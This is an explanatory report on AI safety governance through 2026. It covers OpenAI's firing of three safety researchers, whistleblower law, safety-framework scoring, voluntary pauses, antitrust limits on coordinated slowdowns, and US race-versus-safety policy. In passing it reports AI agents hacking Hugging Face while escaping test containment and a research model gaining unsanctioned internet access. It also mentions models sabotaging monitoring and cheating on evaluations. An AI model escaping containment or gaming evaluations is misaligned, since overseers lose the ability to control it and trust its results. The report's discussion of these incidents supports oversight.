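On October 1, 2026, OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats*. Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact for the outside investigation of the Hugging Face attack. Balesni had been trying to get AI companies to agree not to build models whose written reasoning humans can't read. Wang had signed a letter calling for an international effort to slow AI development.

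A month earlier, the news site The Information had reported that OpenAI's Astra model used a new technique that made it more powerful but revealed less of its thinking. OpenAI started a leak investigation and asked the three to unlock their personal phones. Its security staff saw that some of the three had exchanged disappearing Signal messages with Ryan Greenblatt, one of the outside investigators of the attack. Greenblatt denies leaking confidential information to The Information, according to Hindustan Times' *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*.

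OpenAI says the three researchers broke clear policies on handling sensitive information. In a statement reproduced in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, it said the breach went beyond what the researchers had made public and that it had never fired anyone for raising concerns. A spokeswoman added that the company hadn't approved Signal for such conversations, but that using it wasn't the only reason for the firings.

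The researchers deny sharing confidential information outside the company and say they never received a written explanation of what they had mishandled. Korbak wrote that communicating with METR was his job, and that OpenAI told him verbally the problem was how he had done it, as quoted in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026). He believes the real reason was his months of warnings that people are losing the ability to monitor what AI agents think. Balesni said he had permission to speak with Greenblatt and had removed company secrets from the proposal he shared. He believes OpenAI fired all three for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests, according to Scripps News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*. Wang was instead told that she had repeatedly accessed an executive's email. She said she had asked OpenAI to remove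 this access almost a year earlier, and that she immediately reported opening a sensitive message by mistake. OpenAI's spokeswoman said the company had no problem with the access itself.

The public evidence isn't enough to tell who is right. The researchers' accounts are more specific than OpenAI's, but there may have been a breach that OpenAI has chosen not to describe. The disappearing messages, which might have cleared the researchers or supported OpenAI's case, make it harder to tell. OpenAI had a similar dispute in April 2024, when it fired Leopold Aschenbrenner over an alleged leak. He said he had only shared a harmless brainstorming document with three outside researchers.

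The dismissals can discourage other employees even if OpenAI had good reasons for them. Employees who don't know what OpenAI objected to in Korbak's conversations with METR can't know which conversations are safe. Korbak said that former colleagues were now afraid to talk to third parties. Thezvi's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers* reports that the three wrote to OpenAI's board and safety committees, asking the company to state clearly how staff may work with outside safety groups. OpenAI said it strongly agreed with the letter's recommendations. Anthropic took a more useful step that month when it told employees to share information with METR except in certain categories, such as model architectures. Such a list may be too restrictive, but employees can follow it.

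### Would whistleblower laws have protected them?

Whistleblower laws protect people who report certain kinds of information to certain recipients. California's SB 53 and the EU rules are in force, but the US federal proposal is still a bill.

| Rule | What a worker can report | Who can receive the report | The OpenAI case |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| California's SB 53, since January 2026 | A specific and substantial danger from catastrophic risk, or a violation of the act; only staff who work on critical safety risks qualify | The state attorney general, federal authorities, managers, and some colleagues with power to investigate | Might cover warnings to managers; would not cover messages to METR or Greenblatt |
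| EU Whistleblower Directive, which has covered the AI Act since August 2026 | Breaches of the AI Act | The company, public authorities, and in some circumstances the public | Would require a suspected breach of EU law, and staff in San Francisco would struggle to use it |
| AI Whistleblower Protection Act, introduced in the US Senate in May 2025 | Violations of federal law, security vulnerabilities, or a failure to address a substantial and specific danger from AI | Federal agencies, Congress, managers | Might cover more internal warnings; would not cover messages to outside evaluators |

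Korbak and Balesni say OpenAI told them it was firing them for talking to an outside safety group, which none of these rules clearly protects. They believe OpenAI fired them for their safety warnings. If so, the rules are more likely to protect the warnings they made inside the company. But a concern that a future design would be harder to monitor may not count as a "specific and substantial" danger, especially if nobody has built the model yet.

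SB 53 could still help establish the facts, because OpenAI might have to explain its reasons to a court. If a fired employee showed that a protected warning contributed to the dismissal, the developer would have to prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have fired the person anyway. Congress could close the larger gap by also protecting warnings made to licensed evaluators. The FRONTIER Act would already create a licensing system for some of them.

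### Can readers check a published safety claim?

Even an unredacted safety report can be impossible to check. If a report claims that a model refuses 94% of harmful prompts, a reader who wants to repeat the test needs the prompts, the exact version of the model, the rules for what counts as a refusal, and the instructions given to the person or AI that scored the answers. For the same model, a developer that counts partly helpful answers as refusals could report a much higher rate than one that doesn't.

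*NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims* (Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues, 2026) argues that the most consequential claims are often the hardest to reproduce. It cites the 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index, in which developers averaged 40 points out of 100 and none adequately disclosed how much their training data overlapped with their tests. The index covers much more than safety claims, so it supports the argument only indirectly. The paper's more direct evidence is Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic published a technical report and a risk assessment, and AISI published its own evaluation, but outsiders couldn't reproduce the main safety claims because key parts were redacted or relied on internal methods.

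Their proposal is for NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. Authors would list every claim that a frontier model is safe enough or that its safeguards are adequate, state exactly what they tested, and choose one of three levels of disclosure:

- **Public:** The authors release everything needed to repeat the test, and the claim carries full weight.
- **Controlled:** A confidential panel or approved auditors examine material that would be dangerous to publish. The claim carries strong but qualified weight.
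- **Restricted:** Nobody outside can examine the evidence. The authors may mention the result as context, but can't use it to argue that a model is safe to release.

In a hypothetical example from the paper, a developer claims, based on 2,400 prompts, that its model gives no more than a set amount of help with weapons of mass destruction. The prompts stay confidential, but the developer must disclose that it didn't let the model work as an agent and didn't estimate how often the AI judge made mistakes. Readers would then know that the result is weak evidence of how much the model would help an attacker who gives it tools.

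The first year would need only a longer checklist for authors. In the second year, a panel of five to seven academics and staff of government AI institutes would start to take at most five papers per conference. Members would have to step aside if they had collaborated with the authors' organization in the previous five years. This sensibly protects against bias, but it could exclude many of the people best qualified to judge. AISI, for example, has worked closely with OpenAI and Anthropic.

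Developers could also avoid the rules by publishing elsewhere. Vishwarupe and colleagues reply that companies submit important work to NeurIPS because peer review gives it legitimacy. This is true of research papers, but developers usually justify a release in system cards (the reports they publish with new models) and risk reports, which no conference reviews. The proposal would therefore improve the research behind many safety claims, but not the documents in which developers tell the public that a model is safe enough to use.

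## How much safety work do AI companies do voluntarily?

AI developers tested their models for dangerous abilities and published safety research for years before any law required it. California and the EU now require some of this from the largest developers, but companies still decide most of what they study, how many people work on it and when to stop.

### Why would a company do it unasked?

Some safety research improves products, so companies have a commercial reason to do it. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people rate a model's answers and developers use the ratings to train it. This method began partly as research on getting AI systems to do what people want, and it later helped turn language models into usable chatbots. Companies have less commercial reason to study dangers that customers will probably never encounter, such as a model that sabotages its developer's monitoring.

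A good reputation helps with hiring. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, asks recruits who joined because of a responsible practice to say so to the companies they turned down. Amodei's essay of November 30, quoted in thezvi's *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, says those companies then usually become much more interested in the practice. Thezvi likes this effect but notes that applicants who want to fit in at Anthropic have a reason to mention safety even if it didn't matter much to them.

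Existing staff also apply pressure. In July 2026, more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies called on the US government to build the capacity to "pace" automated AI research through international coordination, according to the think tank IFP. Their decision to address the government rather than their own managers suggests that many didn't expect their employers to slow down alone.

Lawsuits also give companies a reason to be careful, because a company that fails to take reasonable care may have to compensate the people it harms. Amodei wants to keep this liability but doesn't think it is enough to ensure safety. One problem is that a company can't pay more than it owns, so the threat of damages can't fully deter it from risking an accident that would cost more than it is worth.

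Companies may also hope that visible safety work will make a strict law less likely, or that lawmakers will copy what they already do. And some executives believe the danger is real. *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026) describes Anthropic as a company built around the fear that AI could end humanity, and says it is now losing some of the allies who helped create it. This belief doesn't always favor caution, because if Anthropic's leaders expect someone to build dangerous systems anyway, they can conclude that a careful company should build them first. Amodei himself wrote that nobody should trust self-regulation by large technology companies as a complete solution.

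### Did companies keep their White House commitments?

In July 2023 seven companies, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, made eight voluntary commitments to the White House. Eight more companies joined that September, and Apple joined in July 2024. The commitments included having people attack their models in search of flaws, protecting model weights from theft, rewarding outsiders who report problems, and researching risks to society. They were to last until regulation covered the same issues. The White House set up no system to check whether the companies kept them.

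Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, turned the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators. Two researchers independently scored the 16 companies on each indicator, using only what the companies had published by the end of 2024. They agreed on 76% of the 480 scores and settled the rest by discussing them with their co-authors.

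The average company met 53% of the indicators. OpenAI scored highest at 83%, followed by Anthropic at 80% and Google at 77%, and Apple scored lowest at 13%. Companies did worst on securing model weights, where 11 scored zero. The paper gives the average for this commitment as both 17% and 22.9%, but only 17% fits the company scores it describes. The average for rewarding outsiders who report flaws was 34%, which is surprising because a company that offers such rewards has good reason to advertise them.

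A high average could also be weak evidence of safety work. Companies averaged 92% on marking AI-generated sound and images, partly because those that made no such products passed automatically. All 16 reported their models' capabilities, which also helps them market the models.

The scores are best read as a measure of public evidence. Only one of the eight commitments was a promise to publish anything, yet a company with excellent but secret security would score zero on security. The scoring was generous in other ways. For example, Meta got credit for protecting children because it worked with child-safety groups, although encryption on its platforms makes abuse harder to detect.

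The six members of the industry's Frontier Model Forum averaged 74% in the study, compared with 41% for the other ten companies. Early signatories also scored higher, but Wang and colleagues suspect they already worked in ways that suited the commitments. If so, much of the "compliance" would have happened anyway. The study can't show whether the commitments changed what companies did.

### From Seoul to published safety frameworks

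The Frontier AI Safety Commitments, made in Seoul in May 2024, were more specific. Each company promised to publish a safety framework by the Paris AI summit in February 2025. The framework had to define the level at which a severe risk would become intolerable, and the company promised not to develop or release a model if it couldn't keep the risk below that level.

Many early frameworks were vague. In *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency*, Karnofsky (2024) defended this as a way to learn quickly. He argued that a mature science of AI risk might take decades, so companies should publish rough commitments, find the problems and improve them, much as they do with their products. On this view, critics should care less about the rigor of a first draft than about whether the company keeps revising it and resolves the open questions it lists. This standard is reasonable,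 but it requires later versions to be better.

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, December 2025, since revised), a study from the nonprofit SaferAI, tested the published frameworks of 12 companies against a much higher standard. Six other Seoul signatories, including France's Mistral AI and China's Zhipu AI, had not published a framework.

The researchers took 65 criteria from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power, and scored each framework from 0% (no mention) to 100% on every criterion. A firm promise earned more than a statement that the company "may" do something. They then calculated a weighted score for each of four equally important areas:

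- identifying risks, including ones that nobody has yet described
- analyzing risks, which includes deciding how much risk is acceptable
- treating risks through security, safeguards against misuse and protection against loss of control
- governing the process, for example through audits and a board committee

| Company | Identifying | Analyzing | Treating | Governing | Overall |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
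| Anthropic | 26% | 21% | 41% | 49% | 34% |
| OpenAI | 32% | 28% | 38% | 35% | 33% |
| G42 | 17% | 18% | 24% | 38% | 24% |
| Meta | 23% | 27% | 20% | 15% | 21% |
| Google DeepMind | 22% | 21% | 27% | 12% | 20% |
| Microsoft | 7% | 13% | 28% | 25% | 18% |
| Amazon | 11% | 16% | 23% | 21% | 18% |
| xAI | 22% | 21% | 5% | 16% | 16% |
| NVIDIA | 14% | 11% | 14% | 23% | 16% |
| Magic | 12% | 14% | 8% | 10% | 11% |
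| Naver | 7% | 7% | 8% | 18% | 10% |
| Cohere | 7% | 5% | 12% | 7% | 8% |

The median score was 18% overall and only 6% for measures against loss of control, where companies mostly described research they hoped to do. These low scores partly reflect how young the field is, since nobody yet knows how to prove that a very capable model will stay under control.

Other gaps are harder to excuse. A framework that copied the best existing answer on every criterion would score 54%, three times the median. It would score 75% in governance, because companies can borrow methods such as internal audits and risk committees from banks. Yet seven of the 12 companies scored zero on internal audits. All 12 scored zero on the criterion of promising to let outside evaluators publish their findings without interference. Such a promise would have helped METR and Redwood when OpenAI redacted their summary.

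### What a score for a document can't show

A framework can earn a high score for a promise that the company breaks. xAI's framework scored 75% for commitments to disclose risks. But Stelling and colleagues point out that xAI had committed to sharing its evaluation results and then released its Grok 4 model without a model card, the usual report on a model's abilities and risks. A score can also understate a company's safety work, because the company may do more than it is willing to promise in public.

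The scores are also a poor measure of quality, because a company gets credit for setting a danger threshold even if the threshold is so high that a dangerous model would not reach it. Rankings depend heavily on what the graders count. Meta narrowly beat Google DeepMind in these scores because its framework contains firmer commitments, but AI Lab Watch, which also considered the companies' wider conduct, gave DeepMind 20% and Meta 5%.

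SaferAI discloses that it helped write the framework of G42, an Emirati company that finished third. G42 also isn't at the frontier, and ambitious promises are easier to make for a company that is unlikely to have to act on them soon. Outside audits would help with all of these problems except the choice of criteria. The audits that Brundage and colleagues propose would compare a company's claims with its internal records and staff interviews.

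Companies can also rewrite their safety frameworks. In February 2025 xAI promised to have outsiders test its safeguards, but by August it said only that it "may" give outside testers certain documents. The third version of Google DeepMind's framework allows the company to consider how much risk a model adds compared with competitors' models. If several companies adopt this approach, each can use another's lower standards to justify lowering its own.

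In February 2026, Anthropic removed its promise to pause unilaterally, though it explained its reasons at length. Karnofsky's approach depends on such revisions being improvements. Without an explanation, outsiders can't easily tell whether a company has learned something or just wants fewer constraints.

### What happened to OpenAI's 20% pledge?

In July 2023 OpenAI set up a "superalignment" team to work out within four years how people could control AI much smarter than themselves. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, and Jan Leike led the team. OpenAI said it would dedicate 20% of the computing power it had secured by then to the work. Because this promise included a number, it should be easier to check than one that didn't.

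In July 2023, OpenAI pledged 20% of the computing power it had secured to date, over four years, to a new Superalignment team led by Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike. Both left in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the team and reassigned its remaining members. Leike wrote that the team had sometimes struggled to get computing power and that safety had taken a back seat to "shiny products". Fortune then reported, citing about half a dozen people familiar with the team, that it never received close to 20% and that OpenAI's leaders repeatedly turned down its requests for chips.

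The team produced research, including a study of whether a weak model can supervise a stronger one, and OpenAI offered $10 million in grants to outsiders. Alignment work continued elsewhere in the company after the team was dissolved, but OpenAI published no information that would let anyone check whether other groups received the computing power the team was supposed to get.

The pledge was also less precise than it looked. It could have meant 20% of OpenAI's July 2023 computing capacity every year, or 20% of one year's capacity spread over four years, an average of 5% a year. Either share would shrink as OpenAI added computing power. If its capacity doubled every year, for example, 20% of the 2023 amount would be only 2.5% of the total three years later.

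A useful pledge would state the total it is measured against, the period it covers and who will verify the result. Anthropic has since taken a step in this direction with *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, which gives a snapshot of how the company allocates its computing power and describes its plan to let outside evaluators monitor such figures.

### The pauses of 2026

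OpenAI paused some of its model training twice in 2026. On August 18, a month after its agents hacked Hugging Face, it announced a two-week pause of some reinforcement learning, Axios reported. From September 20 to October 1, it stopped training and evaluating its most capable models because a research model had gained limited internet access. OpenAI wrote in November that it now runs frontier training without live internet access and can stop a job's model output within 35 seconds of a halt order.

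These were real burdens that no AI law imposed. But they are weaker evidence of voluntary caution, because OpenAI had just found that its controls had failed and would have had strong commercial and legal reasons to fix them anyway.

Anthropic's delay of its next model is a better test of voluntary safety work. Amodei announced on November 30 that the company had moved the start of pretraining, the long first stage of training, from November to January. The delay, of at least six weeks, was meant to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes him as writing that no incident had prompted it. Anthropic had already moved dozens of technical staff to alignment, security and similar work, and was moving more than 100 others, according to *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* (Mathur).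 It had also found and fixed over 18,000 security issues in its own systems.

Anthropic also paused the general release of new advanced models (Eadicicco, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, 2026). As an experiment, it will wait 14 days after training a frontier model before using it in research on more capable successors. Smaller-scale research continues during the pretraining delay, according to Exame's *Dona do Claude adia treinamento da próxima geração de IA* (2026).

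Outsiders can't easily confirm any of this. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* objects that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original schedule or will see the day training starts, and that Anthropic alone decides when its security is good enough. Anthropic had also kept releasing products, including two new models on November 9, ten days before its shares started trading.

But Tech Trenches also has the best evidence that the delay was real. In October, Anthropic had already told investors in the filing for its stock-market listing that it had put off a pretraining run for more than a month, and that safety measures could slow its progress relative to competitors. A false statement there could bring serious legal trouble, so securities law gave the public a better reason to believe in the delay than any AI law did. Still, we can't tell from the filing how long the run would have been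 delayed anyway for ordinary business reasons.

### How can six weeks become two or three days?

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, added the pretraining delay to its model of AI progress. In the model, the delay postponed dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, according to Lifland (2026) in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*. Lifland thinks the true effect is slightly larger.

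The effect is small because research continues during the delay. A run that starts in January can use methods that researchers discovered in November and December, so it should produce a better model than the November run would have. The company mainly loses the help that the new model would have given its researchers in the meantime. If that help would have made research 6% faster, going without it for 42 days would set research back by about two and a half days (42 × 0.06). The AI Futures model is much more complicated, but this example shows why delaying one training run doesn't delay the whole field by the same amount.

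The 14-day wait could matter more because it would apply again to each new model. If Anthropic kept the wait in place throughout the period in which AI takes over AI research, Lifland expects it would delay full automation of that research by about two weeks and automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four weeks. Amodei wants a law that sets the wait at 60 to 90 days for every frontier company. Lifland estimates that this would delay the first milestone by about two months and the second by three and a half to five months.

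Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, got a broadly similar result for superintelligence. They estimated that a 14-day wait would delay it by 37 days. During each wait, researchers keep using the best model already in use, which is only slightly worse than the new one. Their result helps check the calculations, but it doesn't confirm the assumptions behind them, because they used the AI Futures Project's own model. Lifland also stresses that the estimates are medians of very wide ranges.

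Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. This is consistent with the forecast, because six weeks can use up much of one company's lead while barely changing when dangerous systems arrive. The forecast leaves out the main purpose of the delay, which was to give staff time to improve security and alignment. The delay may be worth far more than two or three days if they succeed, but otherwise the public gains little else.

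### Can competitors legally agree to slow down?

A company that slows down alone risks losing customers to rivals, so developers may prefer to act together. Amodei called for coordination in a September essay, and OpenAI's Sam Altman agreed that companies needed to pace frontier AI development. Amodei admitted that some useful forms of coordination were "legally challenging" and would need government support, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*.

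Within a week, on September 18, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that their leaders' public support for a slowdown amounted to an illegal agreement among competitors, according to the Associated Press. Customers do have an interest here, because companies that agree to improve their products more slowly might also avoid the cost of competing.

American antitrust law prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, but executives can share an opinion without making an agreement. Courts also generally protect competitors who jointly lobby for a law. A conditional promise is riskier. According to Tech Trenches, Anthropic's first slowdown pledge, in June, applied only if every rival did the same, which a plaintiff could describe as an offer. The November delay avoids this problem because it didn't depend on anyone else.

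Altman replied that safety work need not wait for an antitrust waiver, the Associated Press reported. He is right about most safety work, since companies can test their own models, hire more safety researchers and admit outside evaluators without a competitor's agreement. Sharing a newly discovered security flaw is also unlikely to look like collusion.

A joint limit on training is much harder to defend under antitrust law. *Coordinated Pausing* (2023) proposed that when one developer's model fails a test for dangerous capabilities, the others should be told and should pause related work until they have adequate precautions. It named antitrust law as a major obstacle. A safety motive may not be enough to make such an agreement legal. In 1978 the Supreme Court rejected engineers' argument that their ban on competitive bidding protected public safety, because it wouldn't accept that competition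 itself was dangerous.

Amodei has asked the US government for a narrow antitrust waiver for safety talks. Most antitrust experts who answered a question from the US Chamber of Commerce in November opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. Guidance could be enough for companies that want to share test results or dangerous findings. But a law that applied to every developer would be a safer way to set a shared limit on the pace of development, because the companies wouldn't need to agree with one another.

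It is hard to know how much safety work the suit has deterred, because companies rarely disclose what they cancel on legal advice. Agreements about how to build models, such as Mikita Balesni's proposed agreement to keep written reasoning readable, probably carry the most legal risk. An open, voluntary technical standard would carry less, but a company could ignore it if it found unreadable reasoning more profitable.

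## How do governments weigh the AI race against forecasts of harm?

A law that covered every American developer would let them slow down together without breaking antitrust rules. President Trump has resisted such a law, mainly because he fears it would help China catch up. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence and head of Trump's AI task force, said in October 2026, "The risk of not being first is high" (quoted in Arab News' *White House AI task force will prevent 'overregulation'*).

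### The two arguments

The race argument has three premises:

1. Binding safety rules would slow American developers.
2. A rival, usually China, would then take the lead.
3. The rival's lead would be worse than the harm that the rules would have prevented.

The argument for binding rules can take the same form:

1. Without binding rules, competing developers will take fewer precautions than the danger warrants.
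2. A powerful model built without enough care could do severe, perhaps irreversible harm, whichever country built it.
3. Preventing some of that harm is worth more than any lead the rules would cost.

Both conclusions depend on weighing the risk of an AI catastrophe against the risk of a Chinese lead. Suppose a rule lowers the chance of a catastrophe by one percentage point but raises the chance of a Chinese lead by five. If we ignore its other drawbacks, the rule is worth having only if a catastrophe would be more than five times as bad as a Chinese lead. Nobody has measured any of these numbers, and two officials who agree on the probabilities can still disagree about the rule because they differ on how bad each outcome would be.

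The two dangers also affect each other. Clayton argues that being first would help the United States deal with AI's risks, which makes sense if China would be less careful in the lead. But if American companies have to take less care to stay first, the race makes a catastrophe more likely.

### Which premises have evidence?

Whether rules slow developers depends on the rule. Publishing a safety framework takes staff time but needn't delay a release, while a government review before release can. Frazier and Rozenshtein (2026), in *AI Governance by Phone Call*, supported a voluntary 90-day review but accepted that participating companies would release models later than others. They also doubted that CAISI had enough staff for the reviews, since developers had recently released six models in three months.

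A 90-day review would delay the release of each American model by about 90 days, but the delays would not add up as long as companies could work on the next model during the review. Trump said in September 2026 that the United States led China by "at least a year, maybe a year and a half", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. A larger lead weakens the case against a short review, and if Trump is right, the review would take up at most a quarter of the lead in released products. But he cited no measurement, and the best Chinese open-weight models are only some months behind the strongest American ones.

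The evidence that China would take the lead is weaker. Chinese developers have stayed close behind while following binding rules, so at least some rules are compatible with fast progress. This evidence is limited, because China's rules exempt research systems that the public can't use. The United States can also protect its lead by restricting chip sales. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said China was "probably many years behind" in building its own chips, as quoted in TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*. If chips hold China back that much, a modest safety law is unlikely to determine which country leads.

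The claim that a Chinese lead in AI would be worse than the harm avoided is mostly a judgment about how the Chinese government would use that lead. Bessent pointed to reports of Chinese AI tools being used in cyberattacks. Those reports show that the danger is real, but they don't show how it compares with the danger of a serious accident at an American company.

There is good evidence that developers sometimes take too little care. AISI and Apollo Research got less than a week to test Claude Sonnet 4.5, and OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face during a test that should have contained them. No AI system has yet caused a disaster on the scale that the FRONTIER Act defines, so the evidence for catastrophic harm is more indirect and consists of small accidents, tests of what models can do, and forecasts.

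### A plan to win the race that also wanted safety research

In July 2025 the Trump administration published *America's AI Action Plan*, which says the country is in "a race to achieve global dominance". Presidential science adviser Michael Kratsios, then-AI adviser David Sacks and Secretary of State Marco Rubio wrote the plan. They called AI "far too important to smother in bureaucracy at this early stage" and wanted agencies to limit AI funding for states with burdensome rules. But they wrote that the federal government should not interfere with "prudent" state laws, according to the full text in AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025).

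The plan also called for a lot of safety research. It proposed a program on interpretability, control and resistance to attacks, led by the Pentagon's DARPA with CAISI and the National Science Foundation. It also recommended federal testbeds for AI systems, meetings on evaluation at least twice a year, and an event where academics would look for flaws in the systems. It supported open-weight models partly because academics need access to weights for rigorous experiments.

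Kratsios, Sacks and Rubio supported safety research as a way to win the race. They wanted interpretability research because the military can't safely rely on systems whose behavior it can't predict. They wanted CAISI to test American models for national-security risks because those models gave a preview of what adversaries would soon have, as CSET, a Georgetown University research center, explained. Research that mainly gives reasons to slow down fits this purpose less well.

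A year later the results were uneven. The Wilson Center's *America's AI Action Plan After One Year* (2026) checked all 103 recommendations against public records up to August 27. It found that agencies had completed a public output for seven, partly carried out 54, and were still working on nine. The other 33 could not be verified from public records. NAIRR, the public computing program, had supported more than 600 research teams. CAISI had published evaluations of DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM-5.2 and, jointly with AISI, a preliminary assessment of Kimi K3's hacking abilities.

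All three of those models are Chinese, so publishing their weaknesses helps the United States compete with China as well as serving safety. But in June the administration reportedly stopped CAISI from publishing its assessments of models. The audit lists new grants, standards and testbeds but doesn't mention the DARPA interpretability program. That doesn't prove the program stalled, since some of the work may not be public.

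### Why did Trump attack state AI laws?

Trump used the race to justify overriding state law. After Congress again failed to pass a moratorium on state AI laws, he signed an executive order on December 11, 2025. Its official text, the Federal Register's *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), describes "a race with adversaries for supremacy" and gives three complaints against state laws:

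- Fifty sets of rules make compliance harder, especially for start-ups.
- Some laws push developers to build ideological bias into their models. The order's example is Colorado's ban on algorithmic discrimination.
- Some laws regulate companies beyond the state's borders.

Only the first complaint has much to do with speed, and the order contains no estimate of how much any state law slows a developer. The complaint about start-ups also applies poorly to frontier-safety laws, because the ones in California and New York place their main duties on the largest developers.

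The order gave the Commerce Department 90 days to list "onerous" state laws. States on the list would lose access to part of their federal broadband money, and agencies could make other grants depend on a state's promise not to enforce such laws. Trump also asked for a federal bill to override state AI laws, but he exempted state rules on child safety, most data center issues, and how states buy and use AI.

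The order's treatment of disclosure poses its greatest risk to safety researchers. The order required the Commerce Department to identify laws that might force developers to reveal information in violation of the First Amendment. It also required the Federal Communications Commission to consider a national disclosure standard that would override conflicting state ones. A broad reading of these provisions could threaten laws like California's SB 53, which requires developers to publish their safety frameworks. A good national standard could instead give researchers the same information about every company.

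The order was unpopular with many of the officials it targeted. Earlier attempts at preemption had drawn criticism from both parties and some governors, according to DLA Piper's *New Executive Order aims to preempt state AI regulation* (2025). In March 2026 the White House sent Congress a framework for a national standard that would override some state laws. It proposed no new regulator, according to a machine-written summary in AGORA's *White House National Policy Framework for AI 2026* (2026).

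### How did one phone call stop an executive order?

The clearest case of the race argument changing a decision came on May 21, 2026, when the White House called off the signing of an executive order about three hours before the ceremony. The order would have let developers voluntarily give the government up to 90 days of early access to their most capable models. Trump told reporters that it could get in the way of America's lead over China, as Frazier and Rozenshtein recount.

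Sacks, who had left his White House post, had called Trump that morning. He reportedly passed on industry fears that a voluntary review could turn into licensing, slow American companies and let China take the lead. Frazier and Rozenshtein write that another source told reporters Trump simply "hates regulation". If so, the race with China may have been a pretext.

The proposal was already much weaker than an early, unsigned draft, which would have made the review mandatory, according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models*. The May version made the review voluntary and expressly ruled out licensing. Twelve days after the cancellation, Trump signed a version that cut the 90 days to 30.

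Some of Trump's supporters disagreed with Sacks. Days before the planned signing, Steve Bannon and more than 60 other figures on the pro-Trump right had asked for mandatory testing. Bessent's faction in the White House wanted the order signed. Frazier and Rozenshtein argued that blocking even a mild, voluntary process would leave the government with improvised deals now and panicked rules after an accident. Events soon supported the first half of this prediction. Ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department imposed export controls on two Anthropic models without published criteria.

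### The September accord

On September 29, 2026, Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, his preferred name for AI. The companies promised four layers of protection: internal controls, a team to check that the controls work, an independent outside auditor, and a board committee to oversee them. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it isn't legally enforceable. The heads of Microsoft and AMD attended the White House meeting but didn't sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord*.

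The companies agreed on the first deadlines at a meeting with officials on December 3, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. By December 31, they are to form the internal team, hire the auditor and announce a process for controls that monitor alignment. By January 31, 2027, they are to have minimum standards for those controls, and they "will aim" to have a board committee review their compliance.

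This could create new work for safety researchers, since someone has to design the controls and carry out the audits. But each company hires its own auditor, and none of the four layers requires companies to publish the findings or give academics access. A company that missed a deadline would face no fine. The signatories accepted that it might eventually make sense to turn the measures into law, so the accord could become a first draft of binding rules, though it could also give Congress a reason to delay legislation.

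### How reliable are the forecasts?

Governments often treat several well-known sources about where AI is heading as if they were all the same kind of forecast.

The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chairs the *International AI Safety Report*, a research review that governments commissioned at the 2023 AI summit at Bletchley Park. About 100 experts contribute, with advice from a panel nominated by some 30 countries, the European Union, the United Nations and the OECD. The report describes what is known and where experts disagree, but it recommends no policies. According to the January 2025 edition, slow, rapid and extremely rapid progress were all possible over the coming years. That range fairly reflects expert disagreement, but it gives ministers little help in setting deadlines.

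METR's time horizons are measurements. METR records how long skilled people need for each of a set of mostly software tasks, then has a model attempt the same tasks. It fits a curve in which the chance of success falls as tasks get longer:

P(success) = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(log *h* − log *t*)))

Here *t* is the time a person needs, β sets how steeply success falls, and *h* is the time horizon. When *t* equals *h*, the chance of success is 50%.

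METR's estimates are uncertain because they depend on the choice of tasks, the small number of very long tasks, and the scoring. For GPT-5.6 Sol, the treatment of cheating alone changed the estimate more than twentyfold. Extrapolating the trend adds more uncertainty. Going from tasks that take a working day of 8 hours to tasks that take a working month of about 170 hours requires 4.4 doublings. This would take about 31 months at the seven-month doubling time in METR's first study, but less than 18 months if the doubling time were four months. METR's later estimates of the doubling time are shorter than seven months. Because the estimates measure performance in tests, even a perfect one would not establish how much harm models will cause.

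The AI Futures Project tries to predict when AI will reach specific milestones. It combines trends such as time horizons with estimates of how much AI speeds up AI research, then runs many simulations to get a range of dates for each milestone. The results depend heavily on several inputs that are the forecasters' own judgments. The group published its *AI 2027* scenario in April 2025. By the end of that year, it had released a new version of its model and pushed back its forecast for the full automation of coding by about three years. In November 2026, it moved its forecasts sharply earlier.

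Forecasters reasonably change their predicted dates when the evidence changes, but these changes make it easy for officials to dismiss the forecasts. Officials should still give them some weight. If a law takes three years to pass and put into force, even a one-in-three chance that dangerous AI systems will appear within that time is a reason to start now.

### What did officials do with them?

There is no public evidence that any of these three sources changed a US decision, but Vice President JD Vance told Ross Douthat of the *New York Times* in May 2025 that he had read one of them, *AI 2027*. Vance took its warning seriously, but when Douthat asked whether the government might pause AI if it became too dangerous, he said he didn't know, because China might not pause too.

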